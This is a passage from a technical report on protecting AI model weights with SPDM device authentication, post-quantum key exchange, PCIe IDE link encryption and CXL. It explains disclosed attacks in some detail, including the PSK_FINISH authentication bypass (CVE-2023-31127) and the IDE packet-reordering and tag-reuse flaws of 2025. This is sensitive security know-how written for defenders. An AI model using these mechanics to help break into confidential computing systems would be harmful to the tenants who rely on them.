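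*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska) describes how each key update derives the new secret from the previous one through a one-way function, so an attacker who steals the current secret can't recover earlier keys. But the update adds no new randomness, so the attacker can compute later keys. If an attacker may have copied a session's keys, only a new handshake will shut them out.

DMTF published versions 1.3 and 2.0 of DSP0277 on 8 December 2025, according to its *All Published Versions of dsp0277*. Version 2.0 has a different header that version 1 software can't interpret. DMTF changed the header to support authorization, in which a message carries evidence that its sender is allowed to perform a particular action. The new format can also split a large payload across several messages. Its encryption still relies on a counter-based nonce.

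### Proofs and a broken authentication

SPDM borrows heavily from TLS 1.3, which researchers analysed extensively during its design. Those analyses don't apply to SPDM, because it has more complicated message sequences and uses transcripts differently. When Cremers and colleagues began their analysis, the only public security assessment of SPDM was a three-page section on threats in a white paper.

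They used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. The researcher describes each step a participant can take as a rule and states the desired properties as logical formulas, called lemmas. In Tamarin's model, an attacker controls the network and can read, drop, alter or invent messages. Tamarin tries to prove each lemma for any number of devices and sessions, or to construct an attack that violates it. The search may run forever, in which case the researcher has to supply intermediate lemmas to guide it.

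The first study, published in 2023, covered SPDM 1.2.1. The full protocol was too large to analyze at once, so Cremers and colleagues built four separate models, one for device attestation and one each for sessions based on certificates, pre-shared public keys and PSKs. They proved the main security properties in each. But a real device may support several kinds of session at once, and the separate models couldn't show what would happen if an attacker mixed them.

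Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, put all the modes into one model:

| | Separate models | Whole protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22 to 41 per model | 71 |
| Lemmas | 11 to 23 per model | 42 |
| Longest proof search | 53 steps | 261 steps |

They expected the combination to be secure but difficult to prove. Instead, Tamarin found an attack that completely broke authentication in PSK mode.

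The attacker needs no keys or certificates. It starts an ordinary certificate session by sending KEY_EXCHANGE, which any requester may do. The device replies, and both sides now hold the same handshake keys. The attacker then sends PSK_FINISH, the closing message for pre-shared-key sessions, instead of the FINISH message it should send.

The device checks the MAC in PSK_FINISH with the key it stored for this session. In a real PSK session, that key comes from the PSK, so a correct MAC proves that the sender knows the PSK. In this attack, the key comes from the Diffie–Hellman exchange with the attacker, who can therefore compute a correct MAC. The transcripts also match, because the device never received a PSK_EXCHANGE message and leaves that part of its transcript empty, and the attacker does the same. The device therefore accepts the attacker as an authenticated, trusted partner, and the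 attacker knows all the session keys.

Neither mode is insecure by itself. In certificate mode the MAC only confirms that both sides derived the same keys, but in PSK mode it also proves identity. The device had no record of which mode it was in, so it accepted a MAC meant only to confirm keys as proof of identity.

Cremers and colleagues reproduced the attack on DMTF's *libspdm*, the open-source reference implementation, by changing a single function call in the requester's code. Versions 1.0.0 (December 2021) through 2.3.1 were vulnerable, as was a Rust implementation. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-31127, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving the report.

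The attack causes a device to misidentify who is communicating with it. It doesn't let an attacker impersonate a GPU, because the attacker never forges the device's signature. A GPU that supports only certificate sessions has no PSK_FINISH step to exploit. The attack is most dangerous for a device that grants special privileges to anyone who knows a PSK, such as a management controller that shares a key with the hardware it manages.

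The fix is for the device to remember how the session began and reject the wrong closing message. The libspdm patch records in one true-or-false value whether the session uses a PSK. The specification now requires a device that receives FINISH or PSK_FINISH to check that the matching exchange created the session. Cremers and colleagues would have preferred libspdm to store the exact mode, because that value can't distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys.

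With the fix in the model, they proved four properties:

- **Responder authentication:** a requester that accepts a device's signature is dealing with the device that made it.
- **Measurement integrity:** the measurements a requester accepts are the ones that device sent.
- **Mutual authentication:** in all three modes, when the two sides authenticate each other, they agree on the mode and the transcript.
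- **Secrecy:** the attacker doesn't learn the handshake secret, provided that in certificate mode the certificates are honest.

Building the model took three to four months. The main proofs and their helper lemmas took less than three hours to run on a machine with 756 gigabytes of memory.

### What the proofs leave out

Tamarin treats cryptography as perfect, so in the model nobody can forge a signature or recover a Diffie–Hellman secret, whatever the key length. The proofs therefore don't cover weak algorithms, predictable random numbers or keys that leak through timing. They also can't rule out programming errors in a GPU's code, because they apply only to a model of the specification.

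The result also depends on how the researchers wrote the model. Many protocol models give each participant a fixed sequence of steps, such as a device waiting for PSK_EXCHANGE and then for PSK_FINISH. Cremers and colleagues point out that such a model would have missed their attack, because the device in it could never receive PSK_FINISH after KEY_EXCHANGE. They suggest checking earlier proofs for payment cards and Bluetooth for the same hidden assumption.

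Modern protocols usually mix a label into each key to show its purpose, but SPDM 1.2 relies on differences between transcripts to keep the keys of different modes apart. The researchers argued by hand that these differences are sufficient, then added explicit labels to their model to make the proofs manageable. They recommend that SPDM adopt such labels too.

Some parts of SPDM are too loosely defined for any general proof. Manufacturers can add their own requests, and a badly designed one could defeat most of the guarantees. Small devices may save memory by storing the certificates from several connections in one place. Since a certificate doesn't have to include a device identifier, a requester could claim to be one device and authenticate with the stored certificate of another. Cremers and colleagues also consider the rules for installing certificates and keys after manufacture too lax.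 Version 1.3 added more ways to install them.

CVE-2023-32690, another flaw in libspdm, is a programming error of the kind these proofs can't detect. A device reports its cryptographic response time as an exponent of two, and libspdm stored that exponent without checking it. A malicious device could send an exponent of 64 or more, which is too large for the calculation, and C doesn't define what a program does after such an error. A requester in a confidential VM has to read the exponent before it authenticates the device, so a fake GPU could exploit the error without a valid certificate. libspdm's maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 2.3.3 and 3.0.

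### The threat from quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute private keys from public keys in both Diffie–Hellman and the usual signature schemes. It would threaten recorded sessions first. The values *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ cross the link unencrypted, so a cloud operator could record them today along with the encrypted traffic. With a quantum computer, the operator could later compute *g*ᵃᵇ, derive the session keys, recover the link encryption keys sent in the session and decrypt the model weights. Replacing the algorithms after the traffic was recorded wouldn't protect it.

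Signatures have a different deadline because a forged signature is useful only while someone still relies on the key. A quantum computer in 2040 couldn't impersonate a GPU in a session that ended in 2026, but it could impersonate any GPU whose old key verifiers still accepted.

PSK sessions avoid both problems because they use only hashes and symmetric encryption, against which quantum computers have a much smaller advantage. With a random 256-bit key, they should remain secure. But a tenant who rents a GPU for an afternoon has no safe way to share a secret with it in advance.

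SPDM 1.4 added three algorithms that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024. ML-KEM replaces Diffie–Hellman, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA replace the existing signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of SLH-DSA depends only on its hash functions.

### The handshake with ML-KEM

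ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism. One side publishes a temporary key, and the other uses it to lock up a random secret that only the first can open. DMTF kept the four handshake messages and changed what the first two carry:

| Step | Diffie–Hellman | ML-KEM |
|---|---|---|
| Requester prepares | Secret *a* and public value *g*ᵃ | Decapsulation key *dk* (secret) and encapsulation key *ek* (public) |
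| KEY_EXCHANGE carries | *g*ᵃ | *ek* |
| Device computes | *g*ᵃᵇ from *g*ᵃ and its own secret *b* | Shared secret *K* and ciphertext *c*, from *ek* and 32 random bytes |
| KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP carries | *g*ᵇ, signature, MAC | *c*, signature, MAC |
| Requester computes | *g*ᵃᵇ from *g*ᵇ and *a* | *K* from *c* and *dk* |
| FINISH and FINISH_RSP | MACs, plus a signature if the device asks for one | The same |

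The device's signature covers *ek* and *c*, so a hypervisor that substitutes its own key is caught as before. The rest of the key calculation starts from *K* instead of *g*ᵃᵇ. A device should choose new random bytes for each session because the secrecy of *K* depends on them.

The Tamarin proofs predate this version of the handshake. Cremers and colleagues modelled SPDM 1.2 with Diffie–Hellman and noted that an earlier academic proposal for a quantum-resistant SPDM had left its security analysis for future work. The two columns match closely, which makes a serious new flaw in the message flow less likely but doesn't prove there is none.

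### Larger keys and signatures

Quantum-resistant algorithms need much more space. The table compares P-384, an elliptic curve widely used in hardware, with some of the options in SPDM 1.4. The sizes for the new algorithms come from NIST's FIPS 203, 204 and 205.

| Algorithm | Use | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 | Key exchange | 96 | 96 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 |
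| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| P-384 | Signature | 96 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Signature | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA, 256-bit, small version | Signature | 64 | 29,792 |

DMTF (2025) and partners including PCI-SIG and the CXL Consortium announced that the new version aligns with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of algorithms for sensitive government systems. The list requires the larger variants, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, which increase the combined size of the exchanged values and the device's signature in one handshake from 288 bytes to 7,763.

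Certificate chains grow even more, because each certificate contains both a public key and a signature. In a chain of four, these take up 768 bytes with P-384 and almost 29,000 with ML-DSA-87. A server can handle that easily, but a small security controller inside a GPU may have little memory to spare, and a slow management bus will take longer to transfer the chain. Since version 1.2, SPDM has been able to split long messages into chunks.

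### No hybrids

Many internet protocols now use hybrid key exchange, which combines an older algorithm such as Diffie–Hellman with a newer one such as ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. This guards against quantum computers and against an undiscovered weakness in ML-KEM, which cryptographers have studied for far less time. SPDM 1.4 doesn't support hybrids. *Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) explains that the two sides can't negotiate more than one algorithm in a given category.

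A requester therefore has to choose between protection against a future quantum computer and an algorithm with a longer record. For model weights that must stay secret for years, ML-KEM seems the better choice, because the quantum threat to recorded Diffie–Hellman traffic is well understood, while a break of ML-KEM is speculative. A verifier can avoid this choice for signatures if the GPU has certificates for both kinds of key. It can challenge the GPU twice, once with each algorithm, and accept it only if both signatures are valid. This strengthens the identity check, but the session still depends on one key exchange.

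A later version of SPDM could add hybrids, but 1.4.0 was still the newest on DMTF's list in December 2025. That month DMTF published only corrections to older branches, numbered 1.3.3 and 1.2.4. An unofficial mirror of libspdm's documentation from August 2026 mentions a version 1.4.1. If that version exists, its numbering suggests a set of corrections, which would be unlikely to add hybrids.

Software support also lagged behind the standard. The July 2025 release of libspdm conformed only to SPDM versions 1.0 to 1.3, according to DMTF (2025). By June 2026, DMTF listed conformance to 1.4.0 as well.

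### Upgrading a GPU that is already in service

A firmware update could give an existing GPU some of this protection by adding ML-KEM, if the GPU's security controller has enough memory and speed. The update would protect future sessions against being recorded and decrypted later. ML-KEM's keys are temporary, so the manufacturer doesn't have to install a permanent key.

A device's identity is harder to upgrade. Some GPUs have a private elliptic-curve signing key fused into the chip, and no update can turn it into an ML-DSA key. Other designs store a random secret from which firmware derives the device's keys. New firmware could derive an ML-DSA key from the same secret, because a sufficiently long random value can seed key generation for either algorithm.

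The new key still needs a certificate. If the GPU certifies it with its old elliptic-curve key, a quantum attacker can forge that certificate, and the chain is no stronger than before. The manufacturer would have to sign the new public key directly with a quantum-resistant key of its own. It would first need to verify that the public key came from the GPU. It could record the key at the factory, or accept it later over a connection authenticated with the old key, if nobody can break that key yet. SPDM 1.4 lets the GPU store the resulting chain in a separate bank, next to the old one.

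The boot code in read-only memory can also limit a GPU's quantum resistance, because it checks the manufacturer's signature on the next stage of firmware. If the code supports only an older algorithm, a quantum attacker could forge that signature and load malicious firmware. Depending on the design, this firmware might be able to use the fused secret or report false measurements. Updates cannot replace the read-only code, so such a GPU can gain quantum-resistant sessions but never a fully quantum-resistant identity.

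### The December 2026 warning

Quantum computers are no longer the only reason to replace older algorithms. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the two AI companies separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

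The statement names no algorithms, so it's unclear whether the weaknesses affect SPDM. They might be in P-384 or another algorithm that current GPUs use for signatures and key exchange, or in something SPDM doesn't use. The exemption for the post-quantum standards should cover ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so a device that supports SPDM 1.4 and those algorithms would have an alternative. A device limited to version 1.3 or earlier could switch to another older algorithm, if its hardware supports one, or to a pre-shared key.

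## What link encryption protects on PCIe

An SPDM session carries measurements, keys and commands, which amount to very little data. Model weights and prompts cross the PCIe link as DMA and MMIO traffic at tens of gigabytes per second, and software can't encrypt packets at that rate. IDE therefore encrypts them in hardware at each end of the link.

PCIe sends everything in transaction layer packets (TLPs). Each has a header, which gives the packet's type, length and destination, and many also have a data payload. Intel (2023), in a guide for device makers, defines IDE's guarantee as confidentiality, integrity and replay protection for TLPs travelling between two PCIe ports. IDE uses AES-GCM, which encrypts the payload and authenticates the whole packet, including the header (Ying, 2021, *Why IDE Security Technology for PCIe and CXL?*). Someone with an interposer card therefore can't read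 the weights, and the receiver will detect a changed byte in the header or payload.

IDE protects data only between the two ports, and the weights are in plaintext again inside the GPU. SPDM, not IDE, provides evidence of who made that GPU and what firmware it runs.

Two trusted components run the SPDM session. The TEE security manager (TSM) acts for the VM on the host side, and the device security manager (DSM) enforces the rules inside the device. An IDE stream, the encrypted connection between two ports, differs from their session in almost every practical respect:

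| | SPDM session | IDE stream |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | TSM and DSM | A port on the processor and a port on the device |
| Contents | Measurements, IDE keys, TDISP commands | Weights, prompts, results, driver commands |
| Encryption | Software or firmware | Dedicated hardware in the ports |
| Route | A mailbox, with the hypervisor copying each message | The PCIe link itself |

The TSM sends the IDE keys through the SPDM session, so only the device that authenticated itself receives them. SPDM alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from relaying a challenge to a genuine GPU in another server and satisfying the verifier. But the hypervisor can't then use a fake GPU to read the weights, because only the GPU that signed the reply can decrypt the traffic, wherever that GPU is.

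### Link streams and selective streams

A link stream encrypts all the TLPs on one hop between two directly connected ports. If there is a switch between the processor and the GPU, each hop needs its own link stream. The switch decrypts every packet that arrives and encrypts it again for the next hop, so it handles the weights in plaintext and the tenant has to trust it.

A selective stream runs from the processor's root port to the GPU through any switches between them, which forward the packets without holding the keys. The stream is called selective because the two ends can limit it to packets from particular devices or for particular address ranges.

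Solomon considers an attacker who adds a malicious switch. A link stream fails to start, because its two ports must be directly connected. A selective stream still works, but Solomon argues that the switch can at best copy the encrypted data. However, a switch can also delay packets, and the flaws Intel's researchers later found depend on delay.

TDX Connect, Intel's technology for attaching devices to confidential VMs, uses only selective streams because switches stay outside the trust boundary (Intel, 2025). All the interfaces on a device share one selective stream, called the default stream. The host sets up this stream when it connects the device, before binding any interface to a VM.

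The sender of a packet picks a stream by a fixed order of preference:

1. a selective stream whose address or device range matches the packet
2. the default selective stream
3. the link stream
4. no stream at all, in which case the packet travels unencrypted

The last case isn't an error, so a GPU can have IDE switched on and still send some packets unencrypted. TDISP is stricter for interfaces that belong to a confidential VM, which may read or write the VM's memory only through the stream bound to them.

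PCIe's legacy I/O reads and writes never enter a selective stream and stay unencrypted, as does one of the two types of configuration request. According to Intel's device guide, TDISP doesn't require protection for configuration requests, so the hypervisor can keep managing the device's configuration registers. The device must therefore detect any attempt to change IDE settings or address windows in a way that could weaken a stream, and shut that stream down.

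IDE also adds a short prefix to each packet, including a T bit that marks packets from inside a trusted execution environment. The MAC covers this bit, so a switch can't set it on an ordinary packet. But the T bit doesn't identify the VM, and no corresponding bit shows whether the destination is trusted. Intel calls the lack of a destination bit a known limitation and warns device makers not to keep confidential and ordinary data in a common cache unless the cache labels each entry. Packets for two VMs on the same GPU share a stream and its keys, so TDISP and the IOMMU have to keep the VMs apart.

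### Keys, counters and packet order

PCIe has three classes of traffic: posted requests, such as memory writes, which get no reply; non-posted requests, such as reads, which do; and completions, which are the replies. IDE gives each class its own sub-stream, with a separate key and counter in each direction, so a stream needs six keys.

Both ends count the packets in each sub-stream and use the count in the AES-GCM nonce. The sender doesn't transmit the count. If an attacker deletes, repeats or swaps packets within a sub-stream, the receiver uses the wrong nonce and the MAC check fails, just as in an SPDM session.

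A single counter for all traffic wouldn't work because PCIe packets don't always arrive in the order the sender issued them. *Unraveling the PCIe ECN Unordered IO (UIO) Feature* (Mu, 2024) lists some of the ordering rules. A posted request must not pass another posted request, but it must be able to pass a non-posted one, or the system could deadlock. With one shared counter, every write that legitimately overtook a read would look like an attack.

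With separate counters, the receiver can't detect when a packet in one sub-stream improperly overtakes a packet in another. Suppose a GPU writes its results to a buffer in the VM's memory, and the driver then reads "done" from a GPU status register. Normally, the completion containing "done" may not pass the writes ahead of it, so the driver can assume the results have arrived. If an attacker holds back the writes and lets the completion through, the driver reads the buffer's old contents. The counters don't expose the attack because every packet is genuine and in order within its own sub-stream.

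This can even happen by accident. In its advice on relaxed ordering, Intel describes a case where a flag appears to be set while the data it announces is still in a bridge's write buffer. Ying lists deliberate reordering, such as making a flag write overtake the data write it refers to, among the attacks that IDE should stop.

IDE detects forbidden reordering with a second kind of counter, which tracks posted requests. A patent on the same idea, *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect*, describes a packet carrying the number of posted packets its sender has issued since the last non-posted request or completion. The receiver compares this number with the posted packets that have arrived. If more have arrived than the sender reported, some writes overtook a read, which PCIe allows. If fewer have arrived, the read or completion overtook a write. Soni (2021), in *Verification of Integrity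 and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices*, advises engineers to test for this by reordering packets and checking that the counters underflow or overflow.

A long-lived stream needs new keys from time to time. IDE allows two key sets, and the K bit in the prefix shows which set a packet uses. During a refresh, the TSM loads new keys for all three sub-streams into the idle set while traffic continues under the old set. Once the device acknowledges the new keys, the root port switches to them.

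Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues. A March 2026 patch by Xu Yilun, which Tian (2026) reviewed on the kernel mailing list, sets up a selective stream for Intel's TDX, with fixed parameters and no key refresh.

### How IDE_KM delivers the keys

IDE Key Management (IDE_KM) is the protocol that puts the same keys into both ports. Its messages travel inside the SPDM session. On an Intel server the TDX module, a small trusted program that runs on the processor, acts as the TSM, and set-up goes roughly as follows:

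1. The TSM sends QUERY to learn about the device's port and its IDE settings.
2. The TSM generates random 256-bit keys, one for each sub-stream in each direction.
3. It sends the keys to the device in KEY_PROG messages, and the device acknowledges them.
4. It writes matching keys into the root port. What the device uses for sending, the root port uses for receiving.
5. It sends K_SET_GO to tell the device to start using the key set.
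6. Once the stream's enable bit is also set in the device's IDE register, the stream enters the secure state.

To end a stream, the TSM sends K_SET_STOP and deletes the keys.

The hypervisor starts this procedure and carries the messages, but the SPDM session keeps it from reading them or altering them undetected. Once TDX Connect is enabled, Intel's specification lets only the TDX module modify the security-related IDE registers in the processor's root port. Without that restriction, a hypervisor could skip the SPDM session and load its own keys into the root port.

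IDE's secrecy therefore depends on the SPDM session that delivered the keys. If that session used a key exchange that a quantum computer can break, IDE's own 256-bit encryption won't protect recorded traffic.

### The bytes added to each packet

A Linux patch on Patchwork lists IDE's algorithm as AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and a 96-bit (12-byte) MAC. A PCIe prefix takes 4 bytes, and encryption itself doesn't lengthen the payload.

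For a memory write with a 16-byte header and 256 bytes of data, IDE adds 16 bytes, increasing the total by 5.9%, from 272 to 288 bytes.

Aggregation reduces this by letting several packets share one MAC, which goes in the last of them. Each packet still has its own prefix, where the M bit shows whether a MAC is present. If eight writes share a MAC, IDE adds 8 × 4 + 12 = 44 bytes to the group, or 5.5 bytes per write. The saving matters more for small packets:

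| Packet | Without IDE | One MAC per packet | One MAC per eight packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, 256 bytes of data | 272 bytes | 288 (+5.9%) | 277.5 on average (+2.0%) |
| Write, 64 bytes of data | 80 bytes | 96 (+20%) | 85.5 (+6.9%) |
| Read request, no data | 16 bytes | 32 (+100%) | 21.5 (+34%) |

These figures leave out the few bytes of framing that PCIe adds to every packet, and an optional plaintext checksum that IDE can include.

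A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending them in 256-byte packets with IDE would add 8.75 gigabytes without aggregation and about 3 gigabytes with it. On a link that moves 60 gigabytes per second, this adds about 0.15 or 0.05 seconds to a transfer that takes more than two seconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the time it takes to copy and encrypt the weights in software.

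Aggregation adds delay because the receiver can't verify the first packet in a group until the last one arrives. Until then, it has to store the earlier packets or act on data it hasn't checked. A single corrupted packet also invalidates the whole group. Aggregation suits long transfers of weights better than short commands, where an extra microsecond can matter more than saving a dozen bytes.

### What an observer can still see

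Switches need the header to route a packet, so IDE normally leaves it readable. Someone watching the link can see when each packet passes, its type and length, which device sent it and, for reads and writes, the memory address.

The size, timing and addresses of transfers could reveal a good deal about an AI workload. The amount of data sent at start-up gives an upper limit on the size of the model. Later bursts could show when users send prompts, and the traffic that follows could show roughly how long each response takes. Addresses might indicate which parts of a large model the processor is sending to the GPU. IDE wasn't designed to hide any of this, so software that needs to hide it has to pad its transfers or send them on a fixed schedule.

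PCIe 6.0 added partial header encryption, which hides parts of the header in memory requests but leaves the fields that switches need for routing readable. Intel's device guide describes it as a way to reduce exposure to side-channel attacks. It is optional, works only if the root port and the device both support it, and does not hide timing.

### What happens after a failed check

If a MAC doesn't match or a packet counter underflows or overflows, the receiving port puts the stream into the insecure state. Soni adds that the port invalidates the stream's key and nonce value, so traffic can't resume until the TSM sets up new keys and re-enables IDE. Resetting the whole device, or only the function that contains the IDE registers, has the same effect.

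PCIe already corrects ordinary transmission errors at a lower layer, so a packet that reaches IDE with a wrong MAC probably indicates tampering or faulty hardware. IDE doesn't repair or skip such a packet.

An attacker with an interposer can therefore stop a stream by flipping a single bit. A GPU's interfaces normally share the default stream, so this cuts off every confidential VM using the GPU. IDE still meets its goals, because the threat model excludes denial of service. The VM may not find out what went wrong because, according to Intel's guide, an attacker on the link can block or delay the device's error report, and there is no trusted way to guarantee its delivery.

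### Three flaws in the specification

On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and companies coordinate disclosures, published *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*. It describes three flaws reported by four Intel employees, Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma. The flaws are in the standard itself, so a product that follows it could still be vulnerable.

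None of the three flaws breaks AES-GCM. An attacker can exploit them without a key if genuine packets arrive late or in the wrong order. According to PCI-SIG's notice, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), all three could let an attacker breach the isolation between trusted execution environments on systems that use IDE and TDISP.

**CVE-2025-9612 (Forbidden IDE Reordering)** contradicts the assumption that a receiver would detect every reordering that PCIe forbids. CERT/CC traces the flaw to a missing integrity check at the receiving port, which can lead the receiver to process stale data. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes it to insufficient guidance on packet ordering and unique request tags.

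Neither description specifies which packets an attacker can swap. Each sub-stream's counter should expose a swap within it, so the gap is probably between sub-streams, where IDE relies on the posted-request counters. A MAC proves that a packet is authentic and in the right place within its sub-stream, but it can't show that an earlier write in another sub-stream has arrived. As in the GPU example above, the driver would be told that new results are ready while the buffer still contains old ones.

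**CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection.** When a port sends a read, it labels the request with a tag, and the completion comes back with the same tag. If no completion arrives in time, the port gives up. The failed assumption was that it could then safely use the tag again. An attack that fits the published descriptions would run like this:

1. The processor reads a GPU register for VM A and uses tag 7. The GPU replies, but the attacker holds the completion and all the completions behind it.
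2. The read times out, and the processor frees tag 7.
3. The processor reads another register for VM B and uses tag 7 again.
4. The attacker releases the held completions in their original order. The processor matches VM A's data to VM B's request.

The late completion is authentic, and it still matches the counter because the attacker delayed the entire sub-stream instead of one packet. IDE authenticates the tag but doesn't record which use of the tag the completion belongs to. AMD's notice warns that completions can end up in the wrong security context this way.

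TDISP offers a partial safeguard when the device is reading. According to Intel's device guide, an interface in use by a confidential VM must enter an error state if one of its trusted reads times out and retries fail. This takes the interface out of service, but the requirement doesn't cover reads by the processor, which must manage its own tags.

**CVE-2025-9614 (Delayed Posted Redirection)** can arise when the host takes a device interface away from one VM and binds it to another. The old VM's writes may not all have finished by then, contrary to what was assumed. Writes are posted requests, which get no reply, so the sender can't tell a delivered write from one an attacker is holding.

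Suppose the GPU sends results to VM A and the attacker delays the packets. The hypervisor then gives the interface to VM B. When the attacker releases the packets, the IOMMU may look up their addresses in VM B's tables and put VM A's results in VM B's memory. A delayed command from VM A could also reach the GPU while the GPU is working for VM B.

The old packets still decrypt correctly for the new tenant because the encrypted stream belongs to the device, not to the VM. In Intel's 2025 specification, the host loads the keys when it connects the device, and the listed steps for binding an interface don't include changing them. The device must finish or discard its outstanding packets before unbinding, but it can clear only its own queues, and the old packets are in the attacker's hardware.

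Changing the keys between tenants would make the held packets useless, provided the receiver stopped accepting the old keys before the new VM started. Another common way to flush writes is to send a read after them and wait for the reply, since the read isn't allowed to overtake them. That method depends on the receiver enforcing packet order, so CVE-2025-9612 could undermine it.

### How serious the flaws are

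According to CERT/CC, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe connection. An interposer card or a compromised switch could hold and release packets. Intel's security advisory (2025) describes the attacker as privileged system software on the host and rates the access as local, so Intel evidently doesn't assume that the attacker needs physical access. Ordinary users of an AI service have neither physical nor low-level access.

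Severity scores on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10, vary widely. Besides the two manufacturers, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists scores in *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) and *CVE-2025-9614* (2025):

| Source | CVSS version | CVE-2025-9612 | CVE-2025-9613 | CVE-2025-9614 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Intel | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| INCIBE | 3.x | 5.1 | Not compared | 6.5 |

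The scores for the reordering flaw differ because of two assumptions about the attacker. Tenable's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) shows that the 5.1 score is based on a simple attack that needs no special privileges, whereas Intel assumes a complex attack by someone who already has high privileges. Both scores reflect only limited damage to confidentiality and integrity.

Intel is probably right that the attack is difficult, since the attacker has to hold back encrypted packets and release them at the right moment without causing a failed check. Lowering the score because the attack requires high privileges makes less sense for confidential VMs. On an ordinary server, a flaw that requires control of the host gives an attacker little they don't already have. But a confidential VM is supposed to be safe from an attacker who controls the host, so its owner shouldn't dismiss the flaws because of a score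 of 1.8.

Two days after the disclosure of CVE-2025-9612, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation and assessed that attacks can't be automated. GCVE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) reproduces CISA's entry.

### Affected products and fixes

Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores (its high-performance core design) as affected, along with the Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B chips for network equipment. AMD believes its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected.

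CERT/CC's list of 25 organisations marks NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight as not affected, without giving reasons. Another 19, including Arm, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have an unknown status. Someone renting an NVIDIA GPU could still be exposed, because every stream also has an end in the processor. If the GPU is attached to an affected Xeon, the processor could match a completion to the wrong read.

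PCI-SIG responded with a draft engineering change for PCIe 7.0 called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". CERT/CC expected it to become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1, and noted that makers of PCIe 5 systems can adopt it too. CERT/CC also told manufacturers to apply a separate correction, Erratum #1 to the PCIe 6.0 version of IDE. These documents change the requirements for new products, but existing products need new firmware or, in some cases, new hardware.

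It is hard to establish what the processor makers have fixed since then. Intel published guidance for each flaw with its advisory. As an additional defence against CVE-2025-9614, it also recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Intel's *Advisory Guidance* page lists all three flaws with a score of 3.0 but doesn't indicate which processors have a fix. AMD promised to update its notice when PCI-SIG provided more details, but the notice's revision history lists only the initial publication on 9 December 2025.

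Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) marked a patch as available the day after the disclosure. The bulletin lists the specification as the vulnerable product, so the "patch" is most likely PCI-SIG's corrected text rather than an update a cloud provider could install. A tenant can't easily check from inside the VM whether the flaws are fixed, because IDE works below the operating system and, as CERT/CC warns, software may not detect these conditions directly. The tenant has to ask the cloud provider which processor and firmware versions it runs, and whether the manufacturer has confirmed a fix for each of the three flaws.

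## How CXL encrypts cache and memory traffic

CXL runs three protocols over one physical link. CXL.io handles discovery, configuration, interrupts and DMA, much as PCIe does. CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of the host's memory in its own cache. CXL.mem lets the processor use memory on the device through ordinary load and store instructions. The CXL Consortium's *Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025) describes three types of device:

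| Type | Example | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network card that caches host memory | CXL.io, CXL.cache |
| 2 | GPU or other accelerator with its own memory | All three |
| 3 | Memory expander | CXL.io, CXL.mem |

CXL.io carries TLPs, so it uses PCIe IDE and probably shares the ordering flaws that Intel's researchers found in 2025. CXL.cache and CXL.mem put their messages in fixed-size blocks called flits. Flits are 68 bytes long in CXL 1.1 and 2.0, and CXL 3.0 added a 256-byte format. TLP encryption doesn't apply to these flits, so CXL 2.0 introduced a separate form of IDE for them.

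### Why coherent memory is harder to protect than DMA

With ordinary DMA, the IOMMU can restrict a device interface to the memory its VM currently owns (Intel, 2022). A caching device weakens this control because it asks the IOMMU to translate an address once, then uses the resulting physical address in later CXL.cache requests. The host therefore relies on the device to use only addresses it has permission for. The device may also still hold a copy of a page after the hypervisor has taken that page away from the VM. CXL's coherence rules prevent reads of outdated values, but they don't determine who may see the data.

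When a device supplies memory to the host, the VM's private data sits in memory chips on the device, and the hypervisor can send read requests to the same device. Encrypting the link doesn't protect the data from these requests, because they cross the same encrypted link as the VM's. So the device itself has to distinguish private memory from ordinary memory.

Delay matters more for loads from CXL memory than for DMA transfers, because a DMA transfer runs in the background, while a processor may have to wait for the value it loads. CXL's designers aim for less than 200 nanoseconds per load, so even a few nanoseconds of extra checking are noticeable.

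### What IDE hides in a flit

*Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes the CXL 2.0 scheme. Like PCIe IDE, the scheme uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and 96-bit MACs. It protects all protocol flits, which carry cache or memory messages. In a header flit, it encrypts everything except the first 32 bits, which the MAC still covers.

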